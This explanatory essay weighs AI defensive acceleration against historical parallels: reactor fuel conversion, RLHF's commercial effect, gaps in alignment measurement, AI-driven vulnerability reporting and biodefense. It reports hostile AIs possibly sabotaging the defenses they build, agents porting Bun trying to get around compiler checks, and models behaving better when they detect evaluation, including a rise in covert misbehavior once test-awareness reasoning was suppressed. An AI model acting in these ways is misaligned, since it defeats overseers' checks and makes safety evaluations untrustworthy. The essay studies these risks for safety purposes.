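AI might also have to build the defenses against itself. In the discussion following *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Abram Demski argues that if the most capable AIs were all hostile, they could fail to produce the defenses that mattered or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo adds that they could support many impressive defensive projects while leaving out the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of promising defenses, because a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious,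 but he doubts that a company would make the effort.

The closest historical parallel is Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist who, if the FBI was right, attacked the country he was helping to defend. Safeguards should therefore work even when people have misjudged an insider. The Rust compiler is a partial example because it rejects many memory errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But some of the agents that ported Bun tried to get around the compiler's checks. Outside checks can limit the harm an AI does, but people still need to watch for ways around them.

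### Selling the risky capability

Reactor operators used weapons-grade uranium for its neutrons, and could give it up once another fuel supplied nearly as many. AI customers, however, often want the same ability that makes a model dangerous. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it can probably also help someone break into it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rival countries would keep to a voluntary pause, partly because armed forces want hazardous abilities such as hacking.

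Safety work can also delay a product. Kokotajlo expects that making very advanced AI safe would set a company back by more than three months, which could make it lose the lead in a close race. The reactor program faced a milder version of this problem, because slightly weaker neutron beams harm a university far less than a three-month delay would harm a leading AI company.

Commercial demand can also favor safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that companies already want to stop their models from insulting people, whether or not they worry about catastrophes. Software companies fought export limits on encryption because customers wanted strong protection. A company can also sell a restricted version of a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. These incentives work best for harms that paying customers notice and are much weaker for harms to strangers,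 as slow sales of far-UVC lamps suggest.

### Safety research that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that may also have sped up AI. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the method, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes it as central to ChatGPT's success.

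Critics argue that RLHF made language models much easier to sell, which drew money into AI and brought dangerous abilities closer. One critic guessed that ChatGPT's effect was roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Defenders reply that companies would have developed the method anyway, that training on good example answers works nearly as well, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems. One of RLHF's developers guessed that his work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The dispute depends on how soon someone else would have done the same work.

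Technical evidence gives the defenders some support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* cites research suggesting that this kind of training changes how often a model uses its existing abilities rather than adding new ones. But the commercial effect could still be large. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from two attempts in ten to eight, the model may have gained no new ability, but a customer who asks once will find it far more useful. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes a variant that developers use to strengthen mathematical ability, in which automatic checks replace the reward model.

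The same research weakens the case that RLHF makes models safe. If training only makes harmful answers less likely, the model can still produce them, and an unusual prompt may elicit them.

Some researchers defend work that advances both safety and capability if it helps safety more. Nate Soares rejects this argument in *A note about differential technological development* because some safety research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the last. Testing new reactor fuels is a good example of sequential work. Suppose AI safety needs 25 years of such work and advanced AI is 26 years away. A project that brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24, which is too few even if the project also completes 900 years of work that could be done in parallel. But if an RLHF researcher brought AI forward by only a few days, the lost time would rarely matter.

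A funder could try to choose safety research that doesn't improve capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check whether safety tests also measure capability. They scored 26 chat models on tests of subjects such as mathematics and logic, then compared the models' ranking on this capability score with their ranking on safety tests. Two common tests of alignment with human preferences looked much like capability tests. Their correlations with the capability score were 78.7 and 62.1 percent, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

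These two tests measure how much people or AI judges like a model's answers, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would pursue a harmful goal. Ren and colleagues also point to methods that made models harder to fool without necessarily making them more capable in general, so some research can avoid capability spillover. Spillover also happens outside AI. FRM II used the new silicide fuel at weapons-grade enrichment, and biodefense research spread live anthrax to other laboratories.

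### No equivalent of 20 percent

Inspectors can check reactor fuel against the 20 percent enrichment limit, but there is no agreed measure of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend. Developers mostly observe how a model behaves in test scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that the results may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use if it recognizes a test and changes its behavior.

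This is already a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, its covert misbehavior increased, which suggests that awareness of the test had made it look safer.

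*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if every test contains signs that it is a test, testing behavior cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects those signs. The two models will behave identically, however many tests of this kind are run. The argument applies only to tests of behavior, so researchers may still learn something by examining the model's internal workings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one experiment in which changing a model's internal activity made it behave more as it would in ordinary use.

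Governments can also regulate things that are easier to measure, such as the number of chips a company uses or whether a model can complete a simulated cyberattack. But a chip count or an attack test shows what a model might be able to do, not what it will try to do. Enrichment is a better measure because it closely tracks how useful nuclear fuel would be in a bomb, although it doesn't show how well a reactor guards that fuel. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) concludes that countries cannot currently make a workable agreement that bans misaligned AI but permits other progress, because nobody can reliably tell the two apart. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

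### Differences that help

AI has some advantages over the earlier cases. The reactor program had to cover about 200 reactors, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. These companies also depend on advanced chips, whose production is concentrated in Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium because governments could track them and keep them from terrorists or hostile states. Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware would probably be the least intrusive reliable way to slow risky AI.

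Sandberg's survey of past bans supports this idea, since restrictions worked best on technologies that needed large and visible facilities. But chip controls work better on training new models than on running existing ones, because anyone with enough computing power can run a model once its developer has released it. Barnett and Scher also warn that future training may not need as many chips. Kokotajlo fears that if the few leading developers merged, rivals might be unable to check a dangerous system.

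Software defenses are also easy to copy, since a company can send the same patch to millions of computers, but preparing the patch is still slow. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the Firefox release that fixed 271 flaws took more than 100 developers about two months. The programmer pancake maintains the software analysis tool radare2 as a hobby. Anthropic's scanner sent him 372 reports at once. He found no false ones among them, and his project's rules call for publishing and fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

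OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers found the Heartbleed bug, used to receive about nine reports and inquiries a month and now receives as many as 70. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, only about one in ten reports over the past year led to a published vulnerability. Engineers still had to read and answer the others.

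Fast copying can also spread mistakes. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. They also link recent outages at Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation authority to the rush to install patches, though the evidence is only suggestive. Waiting to install them is also risky, because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

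### Can defense be enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favors attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while researchers are still developing a cure. Power and water systems can go unpatched for years because they cannot stop running, or because the company that wrote their software has closed. Frequently updated software such as Chrome is safer. They also cite Reagan's missile shield as a defense that never became good enough despite heavy spending.

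The historical cases support much of this argument. The viruses that cause COVID-19 and Bundibugyo Ebola both spread widely before a vaccine was ready. Defenses that work against many pathogens, such as germicidal lamps, can avoid this delay if people install them in advance, but people have rarely installed the lamps. In some areas, such as encryption, defenders can have an enormous advantage. The missile shield is a poor guide to disease control, because a few missed warheads can destroy cities, whereas an outbreak can die out even if some infections get through.

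Barnett and Scher doubt that defenses can be good enough in every important area. If defenses had an independent 90 percent chance of working in each of five areas, the chance that all five held would be only 59 percent (0.9⁵). They accept that defensive technology may prevent some disasters. But they point out that the threat of retaliation will not deter terrorists who are willing to die, so defenders would have to stop the attack itself.

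None of the historical efforts protected everyone, but reactor conversion and memory-safe languages still reduced the danger. Supporters of defensive acceleration give this as their main reply. Buterin argues that even a partial defense could deter a powerful AI, because the AI would risk its position by launching an attack that might fail.

He also thinks several partial defenses against disease could work together. He roughly estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected would cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system would cut it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect about 0.8 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

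The evidence on germicidal light makes the first figure doubtful. In the Australian care home trial, which covered only shared areas, the light reduced infections by an estimated 9 percent. If cleaner air cut transmission by 9 percent and the other two figures were right, each person with measles would still infect about three others. The outbreak would continue, but much more slowly, which would give health workers more time to respond. One case would lead to about 240 new cases in the fifth round of infection, instead of about 760,000.

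Political support is another weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, complained in the 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay that even COVID-19 had not ended gain-of-function research or led to massive investment in fast defenses. The US funding ban of July 2026 partly addresses his first complaint, but the cancellation of mRNA vaccine projects supports the second.

None of the historical cases involved an opponent that could improve as quickly as a hostile AI might, so they cannot settle how much a short lead would matter. Kokotajlo thinks a hostile AI with a six-month lead would probably defeat the AIs trying to defend against it. Davidson replies that physical infrastructure would take years to build, so six months might not be decisive. The historical cases also gave people a chance to learn from failure, as Congress did when it created BARDA after the failed anthrax vaccine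 contract. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who lose control of a rapidly improving AI may not get a second chance.
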